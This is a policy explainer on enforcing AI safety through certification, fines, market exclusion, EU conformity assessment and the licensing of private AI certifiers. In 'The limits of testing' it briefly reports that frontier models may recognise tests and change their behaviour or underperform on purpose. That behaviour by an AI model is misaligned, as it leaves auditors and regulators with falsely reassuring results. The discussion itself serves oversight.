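# Enforcing AI safety rules through certification, fines and market exclusion

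## What certification, fines and market exclusion are

Governments that write safety rules for AI also need a way to make companies follow them. Regulators in older industries, such as aviation, medical devices and shipping, rely on certification, fines and market exclusion, and lawmakers are now adapting all three to AI.

Certification is a formal statement that a system, process or organisation meets a stated standard. The certifier, a body other than the developer, makes the assessment and issues the statement. A fine is money that a company must pay for breaking a rule. Its deterrent effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability that a regulator or court imposes it. Market exclusion is any measure that keeps a noncompliant system or company from customers: a refused approval, a suspension, a recall, an import ban, blocking, or a bar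 on public contracts.

### One dehumidifier

A shopper looking at an electric dehumidifier cannot tell whether its plastic housing will resist fire, so the maker sends the product to a testing company such as UL Solutions, formerly Underwriters Laboratories. If the design passes, the maker may put the UL mark on the product. UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services* explains that the company's engineers then visit the factories, normally unannounced, to confirm that the units being made match the design that passed, including the components inside.

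US consumer law does not require most makers of electrical goods to get them certified. Among electrical goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household products, requires outside certification only for electric toys, according to its *Selling Electrical Products to the U.S. Market* (2020). But many retailers refuse to stock uncertified appliances, so most makers apply for certification anyway.

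The Chinese manufacturer Gree sold about 2.5 million dehumidifiers in the United States between 2005 and 2013, under brands including Frigidaire, GE and Kenmore. In July 2012 the chief executive of its US subsidiary watched a video of one burning. Tests over the next weeks showed that the compressor could overheat and that the plastic fell short of the UL standard for fire resistance. Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), which the company accepted as true in a later criminal case, describes a meeting that September. A manager from Gree's Hong Kong exporter said that head office wanted to delay any recall by six to nine months to protect sales. He also urged the US officers not to commission another test, because it would show that the plastic was substandard. Between September and December the subsidiary sold retailers at least 36,000 more defective units, for about $4 million, while telling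 them that the machines met every UL standard.

Gree reported the problem to the CPSC in March 2013 and the recall followed in September, but the fine did not come until 2016. CPSC's *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty* (2016) lists three charges: reporting late, misleading investigators, and selling units under a UL mark that Gree knew they did not qualify for. Gree settled without admitting the charges. A criminal case then raised the total to $91 million, including the earlier payment. In June 2025 a judge sentenced two executives of the US subsidiary to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*. Both have appealed.

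So the maker of one household product faced a certifier's standard, a fine for a false mark, and a recall. These instruments did not work especially well. The CPSC links the recalled machines to about 450 fires, more than $19 million in property damage, and possibly four deaths. One of those deaths occurred in 2016 and three in 2022, years after the recall began. The recall had cleared the machines from shops, but some were still in people's basements.

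### Hidden quality and harm to outsiders

Buyers cannot tell good plastic from bad by looking at it on the shelf. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how this problem affects a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and stop selling, so the average quality falls and the price drops again.

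*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is in the same position. Every developer describes its system as safe and customers discount these claims equally, so a company that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot charge more for the result. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to do well financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. We can infer little about ordinary customers from a small sample of investors, but investors have more reason than most people to assess these risks.

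Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes candidly gives plaintiffs and rivals a list of its weaknesses, while one that keeps quiet does not take that risk. Some safety evidence should also stay confidential, and much of it takes an expert to read, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A certifier avoids both problems by examining the private evidence and publishing a conclusion. That conclusion is useful only if it is hard to fake, a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes central to its case for audits and certificates. Because a UL logo is easy to print on a box, US product-safety law makes unauthorised use of a certifier's mark an offence in its own right.

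Even if customers knew everything about a product, its price would still leave out much of the harm it does to people who are neither buyer nor seller. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the loss, while a satisfied customer has already paid the developer. Economists call such harms externalities. A burning dehumidifier mostly hurts the household that bought it, but with AI the share of harm that falls on strangers may be much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not.

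A certificate does little to prevent harm to people other than the customer, since a customer who won't be harmed has no reason to pay extra for a certified model. Fines and exclusion do more, because a fine shifts some of the loss onto the company that caused it, and exclusion lets a company sell only if its conduct is acceptable. But regulators cannot see inside a model any better than customers can, so they may need the certifier's evidence to know whom to fine.

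The case for new enforcement depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds several reasons why frontier developers would take too little care to prevent catastrophic accidents. The companies are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits competitors, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all. The paper finds far less evidence of a problem with frequent, minor accidents. If that is right, the case for heavy sanctions is strongest for rare, very large harms, which also have the shortest track record to learn from.

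### Two meanings of "market-based"

People who call regimes of this kind market-based can mean either that private certifiers compete for business or that the government rewards compliance with access to customers.

The US workplace-safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), combines competition among certifiers with government enforcement. Under regulations from 1988, it accredits private laboratories, officially recognising them as competent and independent certifiers, and it can withdraw that accreditation. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises manufacturers to ask one or more of these laboratories for a price and a timetable; they need not contact OSHA. OSHA requires employers to use certified equipment for 39 types of product and can penalise those that don't. It has no authority over the manufacturers, which get certified because most of their customers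 are employers who must buy certified goods.

Competing private certifiers and a ban on selling noncompliant products can each exist without the other. UL and its rivals compete to test household appliances that no federal law requires anyone to certify. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes sale depend on compliance, but it lets most providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, declare their own conformity without hiring a certifier. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose both for AI, with companies required to buy oversight from private regulators that governments license. Some objections apply to only one of the two. For example, competing certifiers may win clients by being lenient, which is a serious worry about private certification but not an argument against banning the sale of noncompliant products.

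Governments have other options, the simplest of which is to send their own inspectors, who are not paid by the companies they inspect. But agencies can be short of staff and knowledge. The CPSC had roughly 500 staff in 2020 for 15,000 types of product, or thirty types per employee, and relied on incident reports to decide where to look. Hadfield and Clark argue that with AI, legislatures and agencies also struggle to turn general aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with the industry.

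Under self-regulation, by contrast, companies have the necessary knowledge, but their incentive to act on it is doubtful. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 "soft law" programmes for AI by 2019, all of which set expectations that no government could directly enforce. Several leading developers have since adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether these work over the long term. Gree is a discouraging precedent because it knew more about its dehumidifiers than any regulator did, yet the manager at the September meeting proposed to decide the matter by what would least harm the company's finances and reputation.

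Lawsuits brought after a harm can compensate victims, which certificates do not do and fines usually do not, and they do not require anyone to write a technical standard in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that for large harms to outsiders, disclosure will not be enough and liability rules must restore the incentive to take care. But a victim has to know who caused the loss and be able to prove it, and someone whom an AI system has wrongly profiled may never find out. Lawsuits are also slow, even when the cause is a burned appliance. Bott (2026), in *Chinese Company Settles Suit Over Defective Dehumidifier*, reported that property owners and their insurer were still settling a suit over Gree dehumidifiers in April 2026.

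Some people nonetheless think that lawsuits are less burdensome and more effective. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to settle the question by letting AI companies choose between private oversight and the existing liability system. Their choices would show which system companies prefer, but not which one protects outsiders better, since outsiders do not get to choose.

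### The AI supply chain

A regime also has to decide whom to regulate, because an AI product usually involves several companies. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains a general-purpose model. A second company uses the model to build a product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer then uses the tool. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects has no contract with the model developer or the toolmaker, and may not know they exist.

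Each company in the chain lacks information that another one has. Hadfield and Clark note that developers cannot test a general model in every use people will find for it, while users may be too far from its design to foresee how it will fail. Fining the employer for a hidden flaw in the model, or the developer for a use it had never heard of, would therefore change little. The EU's AI Act splits the duties. Model developers must document their models and tell the companies that build on them about capabilities and limits, and providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks of the finished product. OSHA's scheme suggests another route, in which a rule that binds only users also affects makers by changing what users are willing to buy.

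Many of the newest laws and proposals concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The EU's AI Act has a category for models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced, and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can count these operations before release, whereas deciding whether a model is a year behind takes judgement. But as computing gets cheaper, models well short of the frontier will cross a fixed threshold.

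### Each instrument alone

Voluntary certification attracts companies that would have passed anyway. Careless companies don't apply, and they lose nothing unless customers insist on a certificate. Retailers require certification for household appliances, but AI developers often sell directly to users, with no retailer to refuse an uncertified model.

A fine does little to deter a company that doesn't expect it. In September 2012 the chief executive of Gree's US subsidiary warned head office by email that hiding a dangerous product could lead to criminal prosecution, but the subsidiary kept selling it. No company had ever faced a criminal case under that law, and the largest civil penalty before Gree's in 2016 was $4.3 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Announces Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty* (2016). The parent company had also promised to cover the subsidiary's costs. Gree's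 fine was the maximum the law allowed, but it came to only about $6 per machine, and the machines had sold for $110 to $400 each.

The company's real fear was exclusion. The same executive told head office that a recall could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and shrink Gree's market share. That fear gave Gree a reason to keep quiet about the dehumidifiers and did not make them any safer. Regulators also fear excluding a product, and they fear it more the more widely the product is used. Withdrawing one brand of dehumidifier inconveniences its owners, but withdrawing an AI model that thousands of other companies have built into their products could stop work in hospitals, banks and government offices on the same afternoon. An official who has to sign that order will look hard for a reason not to, and the developer can predict that reluctance.

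## What to certify and what a certificate must show

UL's factory visits suit a dehumidifier, which stays the same after it leaves the factory. An AI company can change its product every week without telling customers, and a single model may run inside hundreds of other companies' products. Anyone designing a certificate for AI therefore has to decide whether it covers a model, a finished product, the developer's safety process or the whole organisation.

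### Models, products, processes and organisations

A model certificate covers one set of trained parameters. The certifier sends the model test questions and records, for instance, whether it will write working code to exploit a security flaw. The result is a poor guide to how the model will behave inside a product. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once software links its answers together and lets it act on them, while a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind good controls. The certificate goes out of date as soon as the developer trains the model further.

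A product certificate covers the model and everything around it, including its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, which is closer to what a customer buys. But developers usually run other versions too, such as internal research models and variants for particular clients, and a good result for the main product proves nothing about those. A product certificate also goes out of date fastest, because relaxing a filter or adding a tool can quickly change the risk even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks.

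A process certificate shows that a developer has a procedure, such as one for testing models before release, and followed it in the cases the certifier examined. It does not show that the resulting models are safe, since a company can faithfully carry out a weak test. Procedures change more slowly than software, so checking them once or twice a year may be enough, although companies do drop them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta has disbanded its responsible-AI team and Microsoft its ethics and society division, and that outsiders see little of such decisions.

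A certificate for the whole organisation can also cover models that the company uses only internally, the security of its stored parameters, and who has the power to approve a release. Brundage and colleagues prefer certifying the organisation because a product test can miss where the risk lies. A company may protect its public service well but leave the parameters exposed, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the public version's safeguards. At least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft. The drawback is that the scope is so broad that the certifier can usually examine only a sample of the company's work. The certificate is therefore weak evidence about any one product, and a serious incident or a major release should prompt a new examination.

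What to certify depends on who will rely on the certificate. An employer buying a recruitment tool needs to know about that tool, but a government worried about stolen or unreleased models needs to know about the company.

### One product from March to June

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. In March a certifier tests the model on thousands of invented CVs, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and finds no difference in the rankings. In May the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on narrower data, here one large client's past hiring decisions. In June it lets the tool search the web and send rejection emails.

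If the client used to favour men, the model may have learned the same preference in May. The March certificate describes a model that the company no longer sells. Repeating the March test would probably reveal that preference.

The June change is harder to catch because it doesn't alter the model's parameters. A new certificate issued for the model in late May would still be formally correct. But the tool can now go online and find an applicant's age or religion, which the CVs left out, and it can reject people before anyone has read their applications. A certifier would have to test the complete product to notice the change.

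A process certificate could remain valid after both changes. If the company's procedures require a new test after fine-tuning, an auditor who visits in the autumn can check whether the company ran one, but by then the tool will have been ranking applicants all summer.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the certifier had done another review. Aviation has a similar rule, under which a certified organisation must apply to amend its approval when changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. Such a rule is difficult to apply to AI because experts have not agreed which changes are material. Adding web access is clearly material, unlike correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions,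 but a small adjustment to a filter may seem trivial and still matter as much as adding web access.

### Process standards and outcome standards

Certifiers also need a standard to assess against. An outcome standard sets a result that the product must reach. UL's fire standard, for example, requires plastic to resist a flame, and UL can test this without examining the manufacturer's internal processes. A process standard instead lists the steps that a company must take.

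The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or list things a model must refuse to do, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk can both pass, provided each manages the risks it accepts.

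A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what certifiers' auditors must know about AI and how they must plan and carry out an audit. Accreditors can check certifiers against these requirements. The standard should make certificates from different certifiers more comparable, but the certificates still cover only how an organization manages AI.

AIUC-1, which the start-up AI Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combines both approaches. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing files. A company must have policies and safeguards in areas including security, privacy and reliability. To keep its certificate, it must also let testers attack the agent at least once a quarter. In the recruitment example, a quarterly test would have examined the tool with web access by September at the latest, but it might still have missed the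 use of applicants' religion if the testers had not thought to look for it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to also cover real-world outcomes, including benefits. They distinguish outcomes from outputs, which are what a system produces in a test. For a recruitment tool, the outputs are its rankings of sample CVs, and the outcomes are who gets hired and whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well. Evidence about outcomes matters more to the people affected, but it takes months to collect and is available only after release. Outcomes also depend on the customer, since an employer who ignores the rankings will get different results from one who follows them blindly. An outcome certificate can therefore help regulators decide whether a product stays on the market, but they need another basis for deciding whether it can go on sale.

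Standards-writers often settle for specifying a process because they can't agree on what result to require. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check them. Yet according to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI still has no auditing criteria that are both generally accepted and detailed enough. Until it does, process standards will be easier to write and apply, but they will keep passing some companies whose products are poor.

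### How much the certifier can see

A certifier that spent a year inside a company can deserve much more trust than one that applied the same standard to the same company after three weeks with a public version of the model. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, with cost figures that they describe as loose estimates.

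| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can use | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | Access to several versions of the model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to systems; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
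| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice; tamper-evident records; checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

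Levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor. An AI developer that hid a known defect, as Gree did, could well pass at either level. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because the higher levels were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

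Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the work firsthand, but their employers would gain from more demand for it. Even so, the scheme makes the limits of each audit explicit, which matters because readers may assume the highest level of assurance if a certificate doesn't state one.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

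Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act mainly covers the product, but it also checks the provider's quality management, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the system. The Act handles general-purpose models separately, without conformity assessment. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended these rules in July but kept the basic sequence.

A provider first works out whether its system is high-risk. One list in the Act names uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider whose system is on this list can conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons and register the system. A second list names product laws, such as those for toys and medical devices. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and if the product law requires third-party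 assessment. Under the Omnibus, a feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The next step is the assessment, which most providers of systems on the list of uses carry out themselves. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, checks its own documents and procedures against the Act. Only biometric systems on that list, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, can need assessment by a notified body, and even their providers may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards in full. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

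AI inside a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's law. If a medical device needs a notified body, the same assessment covers the AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. A notified body reads the technical documentation, can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests when the provider's are unconvincing.

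The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the symbol that shows a product meets EU requirements. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. The CE mark on a recruitment tool will normally have no such number, because the provider judges conformity itself. Most high-risk AI in the EU will therefore carry the mark without a certificate.

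A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The company in the example could have planned its May fine-tuning in March, setting limits on the data and specifying tests. It would then have a good argument that no new assessment was needed. It would have more trouble making that argument for the June change, since web search brings in personal information that the original assessment did not cover. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing.

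If a system is not substantially modified, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for systems on the list of uses and five for AI in regulated products, far longer than the days or weeks that worry Brundage and colleagues. The EU relies on providers to recognise when their own changes are substantial, and a provider that wants to avoid paying for another assessment has a reason to decide that a change is not.

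### Why the EU moved the dates

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Act originally set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, saying that standards and support measures had to be in place first, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

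The harmonised standards were late, so companies would have had to prove conformity without finished benchmarks, as the law firm Cooley explains. Member states were also late in setting up supervisory authorities. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only after confirming that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready. The Omnibus also tells the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and the product laws. This gives the standards bodies more to write, but it should spare companies from following two sets, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

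A grace period weakens the new dates. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore escape assessment for years, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Few AI companies will want to freeze a design for that long, but those with a flawed product may hesitate to fix it, because a large enough fix would make the whole law apply to that system.

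The supply of notified bodies is another constraint. Before an assessor can become one, a national authority must verify its competence and independence and then notify the Commission and the other member states. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* describes this procedure for Germany. By 17 June 2026, only 9 of the 27 member states had named both this notifying authority and the authority that polices the market, according to a count by the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had done so in part, and 6 had named neither. The trade association for medical-device notified bodies had already warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Its members have an interest in easier designation, but governments' slow progress in naming authorities supports the warning.

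As a stopgap, the European Union lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, if their earlier approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. The authorities that oversee them under product law can handle the applications unless a member state chooses another body, so a government's failure to name an authority under the AI Act need not delay these applications. The duties for biometric systems begin in December 2027, but no comparable group of notified bodies already exists for them.

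### The limits of testing

Suppose a certifier gives a model 10,000 test questions and sees no failures. If the questions are a random sample of real use, the certifier can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With *n* tests and no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. A product that answers a million requests a day could therefore still fail 300 times a day. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten million with the same confidence, the certifier would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

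Those figures are optimistic, because test questions are never a random sample of real use. Customers find uses that nobody anticipated, and attackers search for wording that gets past the filters. Developers may also have trained the model, deliberately or not, on the questions in a well-known test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors keep their tests private and plant marked items in them, so they can later tell whether a model was trained on them.

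The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way during a test as afterwards. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that frontier models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so results may understate the risk from the systems that most need scrutiny. The paper does not measure how often this happens. It relies partly on METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, which has concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in the laboratory, but a model might learn to do this without anyone at the company intending it. In that case, neither an honest developer nor an honest certifier would know.

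Process audits can make up for some of this because they don't depend on the model's behaviour under questioning. An auditor who reads decision records and interviews staff can discover that the company repeated a test until it got a good result, or that managers overrode a warning. The auditor can also confirm that the version tested is the one on sale.

Monitoring after release also helps, because it shows how the model behaves with real customers. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. Monitoring could work well for the recruitment tool, because rankings accumulate quickly and would reveal a bias. The company could then correct it and reconsider the applicants it had rejected.

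Monitoring is much less useful against rare, very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, because the first report may arrive after the damage is done. For such harms, an auditor can test a version of the model with its safeguards removed to estimate the worst it could do if they failed. But if the model recognises the test and underperforms, the estimate will be too low.

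## Licensing private certifiers

Several recent US laws and bills have the government license private certifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI.

### Regulatory markets

The fullest version of this idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. They first circulated it in December 2019 and published it in the journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. They call it a regulatory market and intend it to fix two problems with how governments regulate AI.

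Hadfield and Clark call governments' slowness in writing technical requirements the technical deficit. Governments usually respond by leaving the details to standards bodies, which creates a democratic deficit, because engineers from industry then settle questions on which voters disagree. This mattered less in 1836, when a private institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions on riverboats. But a 2021 document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers statistical measures of bias in AI, even though judges and juries normally decide what counts as discrimination. The public often can't read such standards without paying. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen of them, under a licence that forbids sharing, though a 2024 ruling by the EU's top court may make those that European law relies on freely available.

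In a regulatory market, the government first sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring tools that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Companies and non-profits then apply for licences as certifiers, and each must show that its methods achieve the outcome. The government requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed certifier, but they can choose which one and switch later.

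Hadfield and Clark call the certifiers "private regulators" because they would do more than issue certificates. A certifier could write detailed rules for its clients, build software that monitors their systems, and fine clients that don't comply. The government would audit the certifiers, for instance by comparing their clients' accident rates, and could suspend or revoke the licence of any certifier with poor results.

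One of their examples is the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find ways around their safeguards. An expert group awards the licences, starting with a broad test of whether a company's work justifies high confidence that even the most effective known attacks won't make the model useful to terrorists seeking certain toxins. The group re-examines licensed companies, often at first, and adds more specific requirements as it learns.

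The example also shows a weakness in the proposal, because red-teaming companies are hard to judge by results. A government can compare car certifiers by counting their clients' crashes, but it can't compare red-teaming companies by counting the biological attacks their clients' models assisted, since the count will probably be zero for all of them until a disaster happens. The expert group therefore has to judge methods, which requires the technical knowledge that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to hire more experts. They expect the job to be easier because an agency would oversee perhaps five or ten certifiers instead of a thousand companies, but there are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers, so the reduction in work there would be small.

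Certifiers could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven certifiers of facial recognition. Three check the training data, three test samples of the results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether the system treats groups fairly. A country that distrusts the panels can license only the other six. A developer then looks for a certifier that all its target markets accept, which could spare it from satisfying a separate regulator in each, even if the governments never agree on a common standard.

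### Competing on leniency

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients.

Hadfield and Clark reply that certifiers would compete only on cost and efficiency, because every licensed certifier must achieve the outcome the government has set. A certifier that let its standards slip would risk losing its licence, and its rivals would have a reason to expose it.

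That reply depends on the government's chance of catching a lenient certifier. If leniency earns a certifier an extra $2 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $10 million, leniency is profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 20%. An agency might reach that level for hiring tools by testing a sample of each certifier's clients. It would struggle to reach it for catastrophic misuse, because a lenient certifier's record could look as good as a strict one's for years.

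Hadfield and Clark's proposal requires enough clients to support several certifiers, and clients must be able to switch between them easily. Hadfield and Clark think competition among certifiers will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies make a type of AI. Even in a larger market, the government may have to cap each certifier's share.

The government must also pay for proper oversight and be willing to revoke licences. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of inadequate oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had far too little money to supervise Boeing's safety work. Legislators may also intervene too much after a well-publicised accident by dictating technical details themselves. Companies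 that expect this have less reason to cooperate with their certifier.

### What a legislator has to decide

Hadfield and Clark would make certification compulsory, and some people in the industry now agree. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes how Anthropic's position changed. In 2024 the company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought the right standards were not yet obvious. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models above a threshold of computing power. A draft federal bill from the same year, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO to check their compliance twice a year. Illinois has already made yearly independent audits compulsory for such companies, starting in 2028.

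California legislators put audit duties into early drafts of bills on frontier models, chatbots and health care, but none of these duties had become law by July 2026. Business groups opposing one bill argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no standard procedures or rules of conduct. The committee's staff concluded from this that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. If they are right, it makes sense to license certifiers before requiring companies to use them, although certifiers have little reason to hire expensive experts until that requirement exists.

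A legislator also has to decide how many certifiers to license. If there is only one, companies can't pressure it by threatening to switch to a rival, but it can charge what it likes, and the government can hardly revoke the only licence. Licensing several makes revocation more credible. Revocation is still disruptive, because all of the certifier's clients need a new one at the same time, so an agency will hesitate longer over a certifier with half the market than over one with a tenth. This is another argument for capping market shares.

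Somebody then has to write the criteria. The trade association TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO, but this wouldn't address the democratic deficit. Hadfield and Clark would have the government decide how much risk is acceptable and the certifiers work out how to measure and reduce it. This division is attractive because only the first task is a political question, but the recent state laws don't follow it.

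If certification is voluntary, companies also need a reason to seek it. It might reassure customers or help a company win public contracts. The most contentious reward is protection from lawsuits, known as a safe harbour.

Finally, the law has to specify when a certifier loses its licence. The first version of California's bill let the state's attorney general revoke it if a certified model caused significant harm, even if the certifier had done careful work. That would encourage certifiers to be strict, but it might also make them refuse risky clients, who need scrutiny most. Revoking licences only for proven misconduct is fairer to certifiers, but a lax one can then stay in business until somebody proves misconduct.

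### Connecticut's pilot

Virginia was the first state to pass a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), and its governor approved it in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Connecticut followed with HB 5222, a consumer-protection bill that also covers baby food, event tickets and mould removal, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

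The Connecticut General Assembly enacted *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), whose section on IVOs takes effect in October 2027 and sets up a pilot that ends in March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run the pilot and may approve up to five IVOs. AI companies can choose whether to take part.

An organisation applying to become an IVO must list the harms it intends to prevent. For each risk, it proposes a definition of the acceptable level, a way to measure the risk and a numerical target, and explains how it will check that certified models keep meeting the target. These requirements are more specific than those of a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

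But it also means that private applicants propose how much risk is acceptable, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have the government decide. The department can reject an application, but the Act gives it only the general aim of preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy harms and "other harms". It could end up approving five IVOs with five different targets for the same risk, and a developer could then choose the loosest. In Hadfield and Clark's design, every certifier in a country has to achieve the same outcome, so companies can't choose a lower one. Connecticut's department could insist on similar targets, but the Act does not require it to, and it has to run the pilot with whatever money is available.

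The Act deals better with products that change. An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, the setting in which customers use it, or its intended use, and for suspending its certificate if necessary. The recruitment tool's fine-tuning in May would probably count as such a change, and its web access in June might.

The department can revoke an IVO's approval if its checks are ineffective or misleading, if it is not independent, or if keeping it in the pilot would be against the public interest. It can also revoke approval if a certified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, provided the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This condition is reasonable because it avoids punishing an IVO for bad luck without making the department wait for proof of misconduct.

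The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it begins. Before then, the department must write an application form and approve IVOs, and the IVOs must find clients and certify their models. The evaluation may show whether companies were interested, but it will probably come too early to show whether certified models cause less harm.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

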